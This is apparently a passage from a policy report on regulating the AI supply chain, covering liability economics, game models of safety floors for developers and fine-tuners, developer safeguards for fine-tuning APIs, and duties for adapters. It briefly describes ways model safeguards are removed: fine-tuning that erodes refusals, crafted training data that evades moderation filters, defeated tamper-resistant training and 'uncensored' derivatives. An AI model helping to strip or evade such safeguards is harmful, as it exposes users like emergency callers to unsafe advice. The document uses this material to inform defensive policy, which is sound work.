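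The clinic can ask the contractor for a separate indemnity, but a firm with no assets can't honour one. It would do better to require the contractor to have liability insurance, and to check that the policy covers AI. In 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, so the contractor's policy may not cover harm caused by what the assistant told a caller.

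## What happens to safety when only one party is regulated?

A safety rule that applies only to adapters can make finished products less safe, because the upstream developer may respond by leaving the safety work to them. This happens in one economic model of the AI supply chain but not in a newer one. The two differ mainly on whether adapters would make up for a less safe AI model without being legally required to. Both draw on older ideas about accidents, which explain why making one party responsible for everything is rarely enough.

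### The cheapest way to avoid an accident

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions. A loss should therefore fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposed that courts ask which party was better placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of preventing it, and to act on that comparison. A court using this test does not need to know what careful fine-tuning looks like, which helps when programmers disagree about it.

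Which party is better placed to prevent a failure in an adapted model depends on the failure. Only the clinic's nurses can easily spot bad decisions in the call transcripts. But the owner of an API might be able to stop harmless training data from weakening refusals at a lower cost than its customers could. If 5,000 customers would each have to spend €300 on tests and repairs, a single safeguard in the fine-tuning service would be cheaper as long as it cost less than €1.5 million. A law that made one party responsible for both failures would assign one of them to the party less suited to preventing it.

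### When the cheapest avoider cannot pay

Making the contractor liable encourages it to be careful only if it has something to lose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. As a result, people who can't pay for the harm they might cause take too many risks and too little care.

Suppose the contractor has €20,000, and €900 of testing would cut the chance of a €300,000 injury from 5% to 1%. The tests are worth doing because they reduce the expected harm by €12,000. But the contractor can never lose more than €20,000, so the tests save it only €800 on average. Since they cost €900, it makes more money by skipping them.

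Strict liability, which the EU has chosen for defective software, gives the contractor less reason to test than negligence would. Under a negligence rule, a contractor that tests properly owes nothing even if somebody is hurt. Testing then removes the whole 5% chance of losing €20,000, an expected loss of €1,000, so the contractor runs the tests. Shavell found that negligence generally has this advantage, although a firm with very few assets will be careless under either rule.

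Even a rich firm may expect to pay for only part of the harm it causes, because enforcement is lax or the damage is spread out and slow to appear. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models firms that deploy AI and finds that they do less checking as the share of harm they expect to pay for shrinks, and stop as it approaches zero.

Governments often respond by making insurance compulsory. Firms with few assets have little reason to buy it voluntarily, since much of the premium covers losses they would never have paid. But insurance makes them more careful only if the insurer can observe their precautions and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't, a fully insured firm in Shavell's model takes no care, because it no longer has even its own assets at risk. An insurer could ask the contractor for test results, but it would have to know which tests matter. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum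 asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that requiring insurance can keep small firms out of a market they ought to be in.

The law can also extend liability to a richer party that has some control over the one causing the harm. That party could be the upstream developer, unless it gave up control by publishing the weights. A third option is to regulate safety directly, which works if the regulator knows what to require.

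### When both parties must take care

Preventing many failures of adapted models requires precautions by both the upstream developer and the contractor. The developer has to train a model that handles dangerous requests well, and the contractor has to avoid undoing that training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economics of accident law here and warns that any party the rules do not hold responsible will tend to invest too little in precautions.

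Splitting liability does not fully solve the problem, because a party that pays half of any loss bears the full cost of its own precautions but gets only half the benefit. The textbook solution is to set a separate standard for each party and penalise whoever falls short. A regulator can do this in advance by setting one minimum level of safety for the original model and another for the finished product.

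### A game with two firms

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, worked out how two profit-seeking firms would respond to such minimums, or floors. Laufer and Kleinberg had also worked on the census of Hugging Face models. The game extends the trio's earlier *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), which had no regulator and dealt with performance instead of safety. It has four steps:

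1. The regulator announces a floor for the upstream firm, a floor for the adapter, or both.
2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The upstream firm builds a model with safety level u, or stays out of the market.
4. The adapter raises the level to f and sells the product, or stays out. If either firm stays out, neither earns anything.

Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue rises in proportion to f. Each firm pays for its own safety work:

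upstream profit = s·r·f − c₀·u²

adapter profit = (1 − s)·r·f − c₁·(f − u)²

Here s is the upstream firm's share of the revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine the two firms' costs. The costs are quadratic, so each improvement is more expensive than the last. The units are arbitrary.

In the simplest case, r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. The adapter moves last, so we solve for its decision first. Another unit of safety earns it 0.5 and costs it 2(f − u), so it adds 0.25 whatever level the upstream firm chose. The upstream firm can predict this. Each unit of safety it adds raises the final level by one unit, so by the same arithmetic it also adds 0.25. The product's final safety level is 0.50, and each firm earns 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25², or 0.1875.

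The table compares this outcome with four sets of rules. Applying the same formulas gives the results for a single floor of 1 on the adapter and a single floor of 0.5 on the upstream firm.

| Rule | Upstream level | Final level | Upstream profit | Adapter profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Adapter must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Adapter must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
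| Upstream firm must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Upstream firm must reach 0.5 and adapter must reach 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

### Why the weak rule backfires

A safety floor of 0.49 on the adapter removes the upstream firm's incentive to work on safety, even though the product was already slightly safer than that. Without the rule, if the upstream firm cut its effort, the adapter would still add only 0.25, so the product would be less safe and both firms would lose revenue. With the rule, the adapter has to reach 0.49 whatever model it receives, so the upstream firm can stop its safety work and still collect half of almost the same revenue. The adapter then does all the safety work, and its profit falls by 97%. It stays in the market only because it still makes a tiny profit.

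The drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is trivial, but other floors reduce safety more. When the two firms split revenue equally, any floor on the adapter between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires, and one just above 0.375 reduces final safety by about a quarter. A floor below 0.375 has no effect, because the upstream firm would lose too much revenue by withdrawing. Laufer and colleagues proved that some floor backfires whatever the two firms' costs, as long as both get a share of the revenue. The range of harmful floors is wider when the upstream firm's share is larger.

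The product is still less safe than it was without the rule if the firms, knowing the rule, choose the revenue split that gives them the most total profit. The upstream firm then takes 87.75% of the revenue and resumes nearly all its earlier effort, bringing the model to 0.245, but the adapter still stops at 0.49 and now makes no profit. Laufer and colleagues report the same result in simulations of other common ways of bargaining, including one that favours the worse-off firm.

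A strict safety floor on the adapter alone does not backfire. A floor of 1 doubles final safety, but the upstream firm does just enough to keep the adapter from leaving and takes all the profit. Left with no profit, a real adapter would be strongly tempted to cheat.

### Why both firms might want a rule

The two floors in the last row of the table leave both firms richer than they were without any rule. In the unregulated market, each firm pays the full cost of its safety work but gets only half the revenue it brings in, so both contribute less than the 0.5 each that would maximise their joint profit.

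The firms can't secure this outcome with a promise. Once the upstream firm has built a model at 0.5, the adapter earns 0.25 if it keeps its promise and 0.3125 if it adds only its usual 0.25. The upstream firm would then earn 0.125, less than if it had never made the agreement. Floors of 0.5 and 1 prevent the adapter from doing this. Laufer and colleagues call such regulation a commitment device and suggest that it may help explain why some firms ask to be regulated. Firms can also have less admirable reasons, such as wanting to burden smaller rivals.

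An enforceable contract could have the same effect, but it would have to specify a level of safety that a court could measure. A three-person contractor that had to accept the developer's standard terms has no power to negotiate such a contract.

In a more complicated version of the game, the firms also choose how much to spend on performance. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 cases of this version with different floors and splits. Floors on the adapter again backfired when they were just below the unregulated level of safety, and both firms again gained when the burden fell on them about equally. In some further tests with a floor only on the adapter, the upstream firm worked only on performance and left safety to the adapter.

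### When fine-tuning destroys safety

In the game, an adapter can only add safety, but experiments show that even harmless fine-tuning can remove it. Suppose fine-tuning destroys half of the safety the upstream firm built in and everything else stays the same. Without a rule, the upstream firm does half as much safety work because half of what it does is lost, and final safety falls from 0.50 to about 0.31. In this case, a floor of 0.49 on the adapter raises safety.

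A floor can still backfire in this version, but only if it is set between about 0.28 and 0.31, a range a quarter as wide as before. If fine-tuning destroyed everything the upstream firm had done, a floor could not backfire, because the upstream firm would have no effort to withdraw. A floor on the upstream firm alone is also less useful here, since each unit of its work adds only half a unit to the product. A weaker form of the argument for regulating both firms still holds. Small increases in both firms' contributions benefit both of them, as long as some of the upstream work reaches the customer.

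This analysis assumes that the contractor knows about the damage and that everyone can measure a product's safety on a single scale. Regulators have to rely on tests, which can miss misalignment confined to one subject. In that case, a safety floor would guarantee little more than a test score.

The assumption of perfect compliance matters even more. Suppose, in the original game, there is an even chance that the adapter will ignore the floor of 0.49. The upstream firm would still halve its effort, to 0.125. Safety would be 0.49 if the adapter obeyed the law but 0.375 if it ignored it, compared with 0.50 without the law. An adapter-only rule is therefore riskier when enforcement is weak, and regulators are unlikely to be able to inspect thousands of adapters closely.

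The game also fits an API better than open weights. A developer that gives its model away gets no share of the contractor's revenue, so in the game it would have no reason to work on safety and nothing to cut back when a rule arrived. Real developers of open models may do safety work to protect their reputation, but a floor on the contractor would not obviously change that work. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) instead studies the effect of legal exemptions for open-source models, like those in the EU's AI Act, and finds that the legal definition of "open" can significantly change how an upstream firm releases its model.

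### Many adapters competing

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one upstream provider and several adapters. Accidents cost the adapters money through fines or lost reputation. The provider and the adapters can each prevent some accidents by collecting data for safety training. The provider invests in safety first, then negotiates a fee with each adapter. The adapters then make their own safety investments and compete for customers.

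Regulation does not backfire in this model. A weak floor on the adapters changes nothing, a stronger one raises safety, and neither causes the provider to do less than before. Tsoy attributes the different result to the earlier game's simpler costs and lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining.

How the adapters behave without a rule seems to be the crucial difference. Each of Tsoy's adapters has a target, the point beyond which more safety data would cost more than the accidents it prevented. The adapter makes up whatever the provider has left undone:

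adapter's work = target − provider's contribution (or zero if the provider has already reached the target)

In Tsoy's game, a legal floor below the target gives the provider no new opportunity to leave safety work to the adapters, because they were already filling the gap. In the earlier game, the adapter adds a fixed amount and fills the gap only when the law forces it to. If the floor is above the target, Tsoy's provider still has a reason to invest, since adapters will pay more for a model that saves them the cost of complying.

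A bank with a reputation to protect probably behaves like Tsoy's adapters. The clinic's contractor has little to lose and might not notice that a new version of the model refuses less often, so it is unlikely to compensate unprompted. Backfiring is therefore a bigger concern with small, inexpert adapters. The provider's higher fee also depends on customers recognising a safer model, which is difficult when model cards contain so little about safety. Tsoy's model shares some of the earlier game's weaknesses, because it assumes perfect enforcement and training that never makes a model less safe. It also leaves out catastrophic risks. Both papers are theoretical and use no data from real firms.

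From December 2027, a contractor that builds an emergency triage product on a model below the EU's systemic-risk threshold will have to meet safety requirements, but the model's developer will have no matching duty to make the model safe. This resembles a minimum safety standard that applies only to the adapter. If the technical standards turn out to be weak, this arrangement is the most likely to backfire, at least when the developer earns money from the contractor's product.

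Competition has mixed effects on safety. In Tsoy's model, adapters generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer product can win customers from rivals. But competition also reduces profits, which leaves less money for safety work. The provider may invest too little because it captures only part of the value it creates. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026) modelled two competing fine-tuners in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* and pointed out that lower prices can similarly discourage firms from investing in fine-tuning, though they studied the benefit to consumers in general, not safety.

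### Moving liability up or down the chain

Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. If the law only moves some of the existing liability from the adapters to the provider, safety stays the same. The provider charges higher fees to cover its new costs, and the adapters can afford them because they now owe less to victims. Increasing the total liability can raise safety, but it also makes the business less profitable, which can lower safety if safety work would prevent few of the accidents.

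The first result depends on every firm being able to pay what it owes. A contractor with €20,000 cannot pay most of a €300,000 claim. Moving the liability to a developer that can pay would give the developer a reason to prevent the whole loss. This helps only if the developer can do something about the failure, and the developer could use its terms of service to shift the liability back to the contractor.

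Downstream liability can affect the upstream developer too. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a doctor who may be liable for relying on a tool that works less well for disadvantaged patients. As the liability increases, the doctor can go from using the tool too much to using it too little, and then back to using it too much. The outcome depends on how strongly the doctor's liability affects the AI firm's design of the tool. Presumably the firm makes the tool fairer to keep its customers, and doctors then feel safe relying on it more than they should. A law that made only the clinic liable for the triage line could likewise change the underlying model, though not necessarily as the legislature intended.

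## What can the original developer do for everyone downstream?

When customers use a model through an API, the company that trained it can reject harmful training data, test the fine-tuned model, monitor how people use it and cut off those who misuse it. However, most of these checks look for hateful, violent or criminal output, so they could all miss an assistant that tells someone with chest pain to wait several days before seeing a doctor. The developer also can't run these checks once somebody has downloaded the weights. A clear account of what the developer assumed and tested is probably the most useful thing it can give people it has no contact with.

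### Fewer models to fine-tune

A developer can avoid the risks of fine-tuning by not offering it, and in late 2026 two of the leading companies offer very little. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027. On 14 January 2027 it will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with every model that customers fine-tuned from them. It gave three months' notice of those shutdowns, although its usual minimum for generally available models is six.

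If the clinic's assistant ran on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, the contractor would have until mid-January to rebuild it on a newer model, using prompts and documents instead of fine-tuning. The closure takes a risky tool away from people who may not know how to use it, though OpenAI does not present it as a safety measure.

Anthropic has let customers fine-tune one old model, as it announced in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). It is still the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, which also includes Amazon's Nova models and Meta's Llama. Google lets customers fine-tune more recent models, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, offers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 by invitation only. In this method, an automatic grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more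 likely.

These limits protect the clinic only if the contractor accepts them. If it refuses, it could use its four thousand transcripts to fine-tune an open model on its own computers, where nobody would check the result.

### Checking the data and the finished model

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two compulsory checks. Before training, a filter searches the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the training job fails if any of this content is too severe. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and blocks its release if harmful answers are too common. Customers can't change the thresholds, and they don't pay for a job that fails either check.

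Screening the data is inexpensive and reaches everyone who uploads a file, but it can miss harmful data and reject legitimate data. Ayala (2025) complained on Microsoft's support forum, in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, that the filter had rejected an organisation's data as violent when the organisation needed those examples to build a classifier. Microsoft had already allowed the organisation to adjust the filters on finished models, but that permission did not cover training.

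People can also get harmful data past a filter. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes an experiment in which training a model on ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of $0.20, overrode many of its safeguards. The researchers then wrote training examples that weren't explicitly harmful, and content moderation did not flag them. The contractor isn't trying to evade a filter, but its transcripts could still weaken a model's refusals without containing anything a filter would catch.

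Testing the finished model is more useful because it can reveal damage whatever the cause. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories that OpenAI tests, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on committing crimes. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed.

Such a test uses some of the developer's computing time and can cause customers a good deal of confusion. In a forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model failed after being retrained with data and settings that had passed before. A reply said that OpenAI had issued an update to prevent the problem from recurring. A small firm in that position could waste days looking for a fault in its own data.

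The 13 categories do not include sending a patient to the wrong queue. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own tests, but it retired its evaluation dashboard on 30 November 2026 and now directs them to another tool, Promptfoo. The contractor would still need nurses to write the test cases.

### Showing customers what changed

A developer can also give customers checkpoints, so they can return to a version from before something went wrong. OpenAI saves one after each pass through the training data and keeps the last three. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes a similar service, which saves intermediate checkpoints unless the customer turns this off.

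One checkpoint per pass through the training data is too few for the insecure-code experiments, in which models became misaligned during the first pass. Saving ten per pass would be better. With LoRA this should take fairly little storage, since only the small set of extra weights changes.

Customers also need to know which checkpoint to choose. *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Finetuning* (Lee, 2025) describes a Microsoft feature that automatically evaluates each checkpoint during reinforcement fine-tuning. A developer could use the same system to test the original model and every checkpoint on the same set of harmful requests, then show the customer how the scores changed. The fine-tuning guides from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google don't describe a standard comparison of this kind. Google offers an optional evaluation, but the customer has to choose what it measures. Microsoft ranks models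 by how well they resist producing harmful content, which would help the contractor pick a model but wouldn't show how the contractor's own training had changed it.

Someone trying to remove a model's safeguards could use detailed scores to find a version that only just passes. Rounding the scores and keeping the test questions secret would make this harder, and an honest customer would lose very little.

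### Leaving a safety margin

Developers increasingly write safety cases, structured arguments backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If a company sells fine-tuning, its safety case should cover the models its customers are likely to make as well as the one it trained. Engineers design a bridge to carry more than the heaviest expected lorry, and a developer could leave a similar margin:

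margin = highest acceptable rate of unsafe answers − worst rate after the tested modifications

Suppose the highest acceptable rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests is 5%. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 100 harmless examples, the rate was 2.4%, or 2.6 percentage points below the limit. After 5,000 examples, it was 44.8%, or 39.8 points above the limit. Given these results, the developer could allow small fine-tuning jobs and either refuse large ones or mix safety examples into them and test again. It should also repeat each run with several random seeds.

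Starting with a safer model does not guarantee a bigger margin. In the same experiments, the copy of Llama with extra safety training started as the safest and ended up the worst after full fine-tuning. The developer therefore has to measure the margin after modification, and only an API owner can restrict customers to the modifications it has tested. Williams and colleagues note that upstream developers are unlikely to predict the risks of every possible change. A safety case can still cover the common ones, but this takes a few dozen training runs for each new model.

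### Filters, vetting and monitoring

An integrator doesn't change the model's weights, so the developer helps mostly through filters around the model. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes four adjustable filters for Gemini, covering hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content. They have been off by default since Gemini 2.5 Flash. Customers can't turn off the separate filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal data. Microsoft's adjustable filters are on by default, according to its 2025 documentation.

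A contractor that never opens the settings would therefore get much more filtering from Microsoft than from Google. This is odd, because Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* recommends the adjustable filters as a base level of safety for applications that deal directly with users. Safe defaults greatly reduced break-ins to business accounts, and they help the customers who don't know what to change.

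A clinic might still have good reason to turn a filter off. A filter for sexual content could block advice about a sexually transmitted infection, and Google Cloud acknowledges that its filters sometimes block harmless answers. Making the contractor decide would be better than silently deciding for them.

None of the four filters would stop the assistant from telling the heart patient to wait. Google Cloud also suggests using a second, cheaper Gemini model to check messages against the customer's own rules. The contractor could have it flag any caller with chest pain whom the assistant has not sent to emergency care. This would add some cost and delay to every call, but it is the only one of Google's tools here that the contractor could set up to catch the clinic's main danger. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* offers integrators a free moderation tool, which covers unsafe content in general.

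Vetting customers reaches far fewer people. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, people who work in cybersecurity or the life sciences can apply for access with adjusted safeguards, and Anthropic makes some models, such as Claude Mythos 5, available only to approved parties. Vetting makes sense when the danger depends on who the user is, as with hacking. It would not help the clinic much, because the contractor is who it claims to be and has no bad intentions, but lacks experience.

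Monitoring covers everyone who uses the service. Anthropic looks for violations of its policy and can warn a customer or slow, suspend or end its access. According to a 2025 version of its documentation, Google Cloud may store suspicious prompts for up to 30 days while it investigates. These companies can see what the assistant told a caller, but not what happened to the caller afterwards.

Monitoring reduces customers' privacy. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, on every platform that offered them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company dropped the requirement less than three months later, after business customers objected. OpenAI had recently announced a system meant to check for misuse without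 keeping the text. Such a system would appeal to a clinic whose patients describe their symptoms to the model.

Cutting off access is the quickest way to stop harm from a model behind an API, but it can also cause harm. If the developer suspends the contractor's account at two in the morning, calls will go unanswered. The contractor should route calls to a person whenever the model is unavailable, a backup it needs for ordinary breakdowns anyway.

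### What the terms allow

A developer can write terms of use with little effort, and they bind everyone who accepts them. Anthropic applies its policy to businesses that use Claude through its API, a cloud provider or a reseller. Under the policy, interpreting a person's symptoms for triage is a high-risk use. A qualified person with authority to change each recommendation must review it before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. The patient must also know that AI helped produce the advice.

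A clinic that lets an assistant decide by itself how soon a caller needs care would therefore break Anthropic's terms. The rule could have saved the man with the heart attack, since a nurse reading the recommendation might have sent an ambulance. But if the line takes 300 calls a day and each review takes two minutes, the clinic needs ten hours of nurses' time every day, which may be most of what it hoped to save.

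Anthropic would struggle to enforce this rule. It can see the text that passes through its API but can't easily tell whether a nurse read it. The clinic can tell, so the contractor should include the requirement in its contract with the clinic. Otherwise the clinic may never learn about it.

### Gatekeepers

Many people who build on these models object that such controls let a few companies decide what everyone else may make, and a good deal of evidence supports the objection. Ayala's organisation could not train a classifier on its own data. OpenAI's monitoring mistook a Canadian government safety test for political campaigning. Anthropic forbids erotic chatbots, which are legal in many countries. It also forbids customers from training AI models on Claude's output without permission, a rule that also protects it from competitors. It may relax some restrictions for government customers,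 an option a three-person firm does not have.

Customers who object to a developer's rules can go elsewhere to some extent, because companies' rules differ and open models are available to anyone. But a contractor that has spent months fitting its product to one model can't switch in a week, and switching would help little if every strong model had the same restriction. Competition also rewards the developer with the fewest conditions, so customers' ability to switch is a poor defence of strict conditions.

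Another reply is that removing the developer's control leaves the decision to the contractor, who has less evidence and may not realise there is anything to decide. I find this more persuasive as an argument for tests than for bans. A test showing that the model has become less safe gives the contractor information it would otherwise lack, whereas a ban on a lawful product replaces the customer's judgment with the developer's.

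Developers could meet much of the objection by publishing their criteria, giving reasons for each refusal and having a person hear appeals. They could also reserve outright refusal for severe dangers and let customers who explain their reasons proceed past lesser warnings. These steps would take some staff time. Williams and colleagues see a related risk that regulation could stifle innovation by pushing upstream developers to be overly restrictive. A law that penalised developers for every harmful derivative, but never for a wrongful refusal, would probably have that effect.

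### After the weights are published

Screening, compulsory tests, monitoring and suspension all end when someone downloads the weights, leaving only what the developer built into the model or attached to it beforehand. In 2024, the non-profit Partnership on AI and GitHub held a workshop on the subject. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* lists the 15 measures that resulted and marks durable safeguards inside the model as an idea that merits exploration.

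Researchers have since explored two main approaches. Some train a model against simulated attempts to undo its safeguards, hoping that real attempts will also fail. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported promising results with this method in 2024, but another team soon found that small changes to the fine-tuning procedure could defeat it. Others leave dangerous material out of the original training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without certain biological knowledge were much harder to teach it through fine-tuning, though they could still use it if someone supplied it in the prompt.

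Leaving out knowledge can't solve the clinic's problem, because a triage model has to know about heart attacks and overdoses. It needs to use that knowledge carefully, and careful behaviour has proved much easier to remove. The popularity of "uncensored" derivatives on Hugging Face in late 2026 suggests that the makers of open models had not found a way to prevent this.

A developer should therefore assume that its safeguards will fail, and test before release what the model can do without them. Partnership on AI suggests fine-tuning a model to behave as badly as possible and testing the result. OpenAI did something similar in 2025 before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. If the fine-tuned model is too dangerous, the developer can keep the original behind an API. It could also start with an API and publish the weights later, although it can't undo publication.

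For less dangerous models, a developer can publish safety tools alongside the weights. Meta's Llama Guard is a separate model that checks prompts and replies. The contractor could run it alongside the assistant, but it protects only those who install it. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but Partnership on AI warns that such terms may be hard to enforce, and people often drop them when publishing derivative models.

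Hosts have more power than the developer at this stage. A library such as Hugging Face can delete listings, make users accept conditions before downloading, and test popular derivatives against their originals. Testing every model would be wasteful, since most have hardly any users. If the library showed the results beside the download button, the contractor would see them before building anything. But the host would have to pay for the tests, and people who disliked their scores could publish somewhere else.

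A cloud host that also runs the models can do almost as much as an API owner. Partnership on AI notes that such a host can monitor use. It could also test each model before deploying it, as OpenAI does with its own. Amazon lets customers import models they fine-tuned elsewhere and tells them to make sure they comply with the model's licence. A compulsory safety test at import would catch some damaged models that the original developers could not reach, though it would create another gatekeeper.

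### A component with stated assumptions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that anyone can establish safety by looking at a model. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they argue that whether an output does harm depends on its context, which the model often lacks. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender will add a link to a fraudulent website. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, such as in email filters.

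Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no test of the model alone could show the clinic's line to be safe. "Come in on Thursday" is good advice for a sore knee but terrible advice for chest pain. But models also differ within a single context. In Nakao and Takemoto's simulated hospital room, where every model had the same role and instructions, Llama models violated medical ethics about six times as often as Claude models. Narayanan and Kapoor were mostly concerned with deliberate misuse, and had argued in 2023 that alignment does protect against accidental harm, which is the kind the clinic has to worry about.

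Car manufacturers have worked with this problem for years. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a component as a "safety element out of context", without knowing which car it will go into. The supplier assumes what the component will do and what the car will require of it, designs and tests it accordingly, and delivers it with those assumptions in writing. The carmaker must then check the assumptions against the real car.

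Suppose a supplier sells a chip on the assumption that the car can tolerate a fault for 100 milliseconds. That may be fine for a seat heater, but power steering must react within 50. A carmaker that wants to use the chip for power steering has to add another safeguard, have the supplier change the chip, or buy a different one. It can't rely on the supplier's tests alone, because they were based on the 100-millisecond assumption.

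A model developer could do the same without knowing anything about the clinic. The sheet below is written as if the contractor had downloaded Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The fine-tuning figures come from Guo and colleagues, and the other entries are invented.

| Subject | What the developer assumed or found | What the contractor must check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | General conversation with adults; no emergency use | Whether it can sort emergencies, using cases that nurses have written |
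| Input | Typed English | Speech-recognition errors, and callers who are breathless, confused or have strong accents |
| Fine-tuning | With LoRA, 100 harmless examples left 2.4% of answers to harmful requests unsafe; 5,000 left 44.8% | The same test before and after training on the 4,000 transcripts |
| Known weakness | May obey a plausible instruction to delay urgent help | Whether any prompt or clinic protocol could cause this |
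| Supervision | A person can take over at any time | Whether callers can reach a nurse whenever the line is open |
| Corrections | The developer announces faults but cannot replace downloaded copies | Who reads the announcements, and whether the firm kept the original model |

A careful contractor would stop at the first row, because the developer never assumed that anyone would use the model in emergencies. The contractor could send every caller who mentions chest pain straight to a nurse, choose a model whose developer had tested it for triage, or run the missing tests itself.

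A sheet like this should take developers little extra work, because they already run many of the tests. But they may be reluctant to list weaknesses that competitors could quote. They may also be tempted to write assumptions so broad that they amount to a disclaimer, such as "the customer ensures appropriate oversight." An assumption is useful only if the contractor can check it, as with "a nurse can take over within one minute."

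The comparison with cars works better for integrators than for fine-tuners. A carmaker normally installs the chip unchanged, but a fine-tuner alters the model itself, and the developer's evidence then covers only the kinds of change the developer tested. Anyone who publishes a fine-tuned version would have to repeat the tests and issue a new sheet. If they copied the old one, the contractor would be relying on measurements of a different model.

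## Which duties could the adapters themselves carry?

Adapters could have a duty to test what they changed, keep a record of it and report any harm. A three-person firm can afford this, and an upstream developer that has published its weights can't do it for them. Requiring a licensed person to sign off every adapted model would cost more and would face several of the obstacles that defeated licensing in software. Official approval before launch is the most expensive option and makes sense mainly where a mistake could kill somebody, as on the clinic's telephone line.

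### Whom to regulate

Williams and colleagues give the fullest policy analysis of this question, comparing three approaches. A government could regulate adapters directly, make upstream developers limit the risks of adaptation, or pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law (the law of compensation for harm).

Rules that applied directly to adapters would let a regulator act against a dangerous one without waiting for the upstream developer. But they would also bring thousands of small firms under supervision. Some would leave the market, and others would ignore the rules because they couldn't afford to comply or didn't expect anyone to check. If every adapter had to write a safety case, there might be too few people able to write good ones, and regulators would have less time to read each.

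Upstream rules would cover a few companies that have money and specialists and already do some of what the rules would require. A government might require them to test how modifications could make a model dangerous, vet customers, or block fine-tuning jobs that use more than a tenth of the computing power used to train the original model. Many of these duties are impractical for models with open weights. A regulator with powers only over upstream developers also couldn't act against an adapter who evaded the developers' controls. A developer might set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbade it to do itself.

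Tort law can deal with harms that nobody predicted, but only after they happen, and victims often struggle to show what a developer did wrong. Guidance isn't binding, but a court might use it to decide what reasonable care involves, which would help because fine-tuners have few settled customs.

Williams and colleagues recommend publishing guidance now and covering adaptation in any rules for upstream developers. They expect upstream rules to be necessary because those companies can reduce many of the risks without greatly increasing the number of parties being regulated. They recommend adding rules for adapters if modified models still cause enough harm, but only for adapters whose changes raise risk to an unacceptable level, and only if regulating them would meaningfully reduce that risk.

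This plan depends on evidence that may never be collected, because the causes of harm will stay hard to prove if nobody has to record which model a product uses or report what went wrong. Williams and colleagues say regulators would learn more about adapters from light duties such as registration, which seems a good reason to introduce those duties early.

### Picking out the risky adapters

A good criterion for deciding which adapters to regulate would track risk, be easy to measure and hard to game, and leave most harmless adapters alone. Williams and colleagues list fifteen candidates, and each has drawbacks. The table applies seven of them to the clinic's contractor, whose harmless transcripts may have weakened a model's refusals, and to a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals on purpose.

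| Criterion | Would it catch the contractor? | Would it catch the hobbyist? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of employees | No | No |
| Control over the weights | Only if it uses open weights | Yes |
| Computing power used for the change | No | No |
| Training data on a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons | No | Probably not |
| Altered safety features | Only if somebody tests the model | Yes |
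| Large gain in capability | Probably not | No |
| Original safety case no longer holds | Yes, if the developer wrote one that excludes emergencies | Yes, if the developer wrote one that relies on refusals |

The criteria that are easiest to measure miss both of them, so Williams and colleagues would combine several. An adapter would have duties only if the original model was regulated, and only if the adapter had knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had another reason to expect an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the upstream developer. The adapter would then have to register and show either that the change had not raised the risk too far or that new safeguards had reduced it.

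This test works for the hobbyist if the original model is regulated. It would probably miss the contractor, who may have started from a small unregulated model and doesn't know that the transcripts damaged it. It also gives the contractor a reason not to check for damage. Lawmakers could fix this by covering anyone who knew of the damage or would have found it with a standard test. Williams and colleagues, however, are largely concerned with severe dangers such as weapons, and they say that rules against accidental harm would look different.

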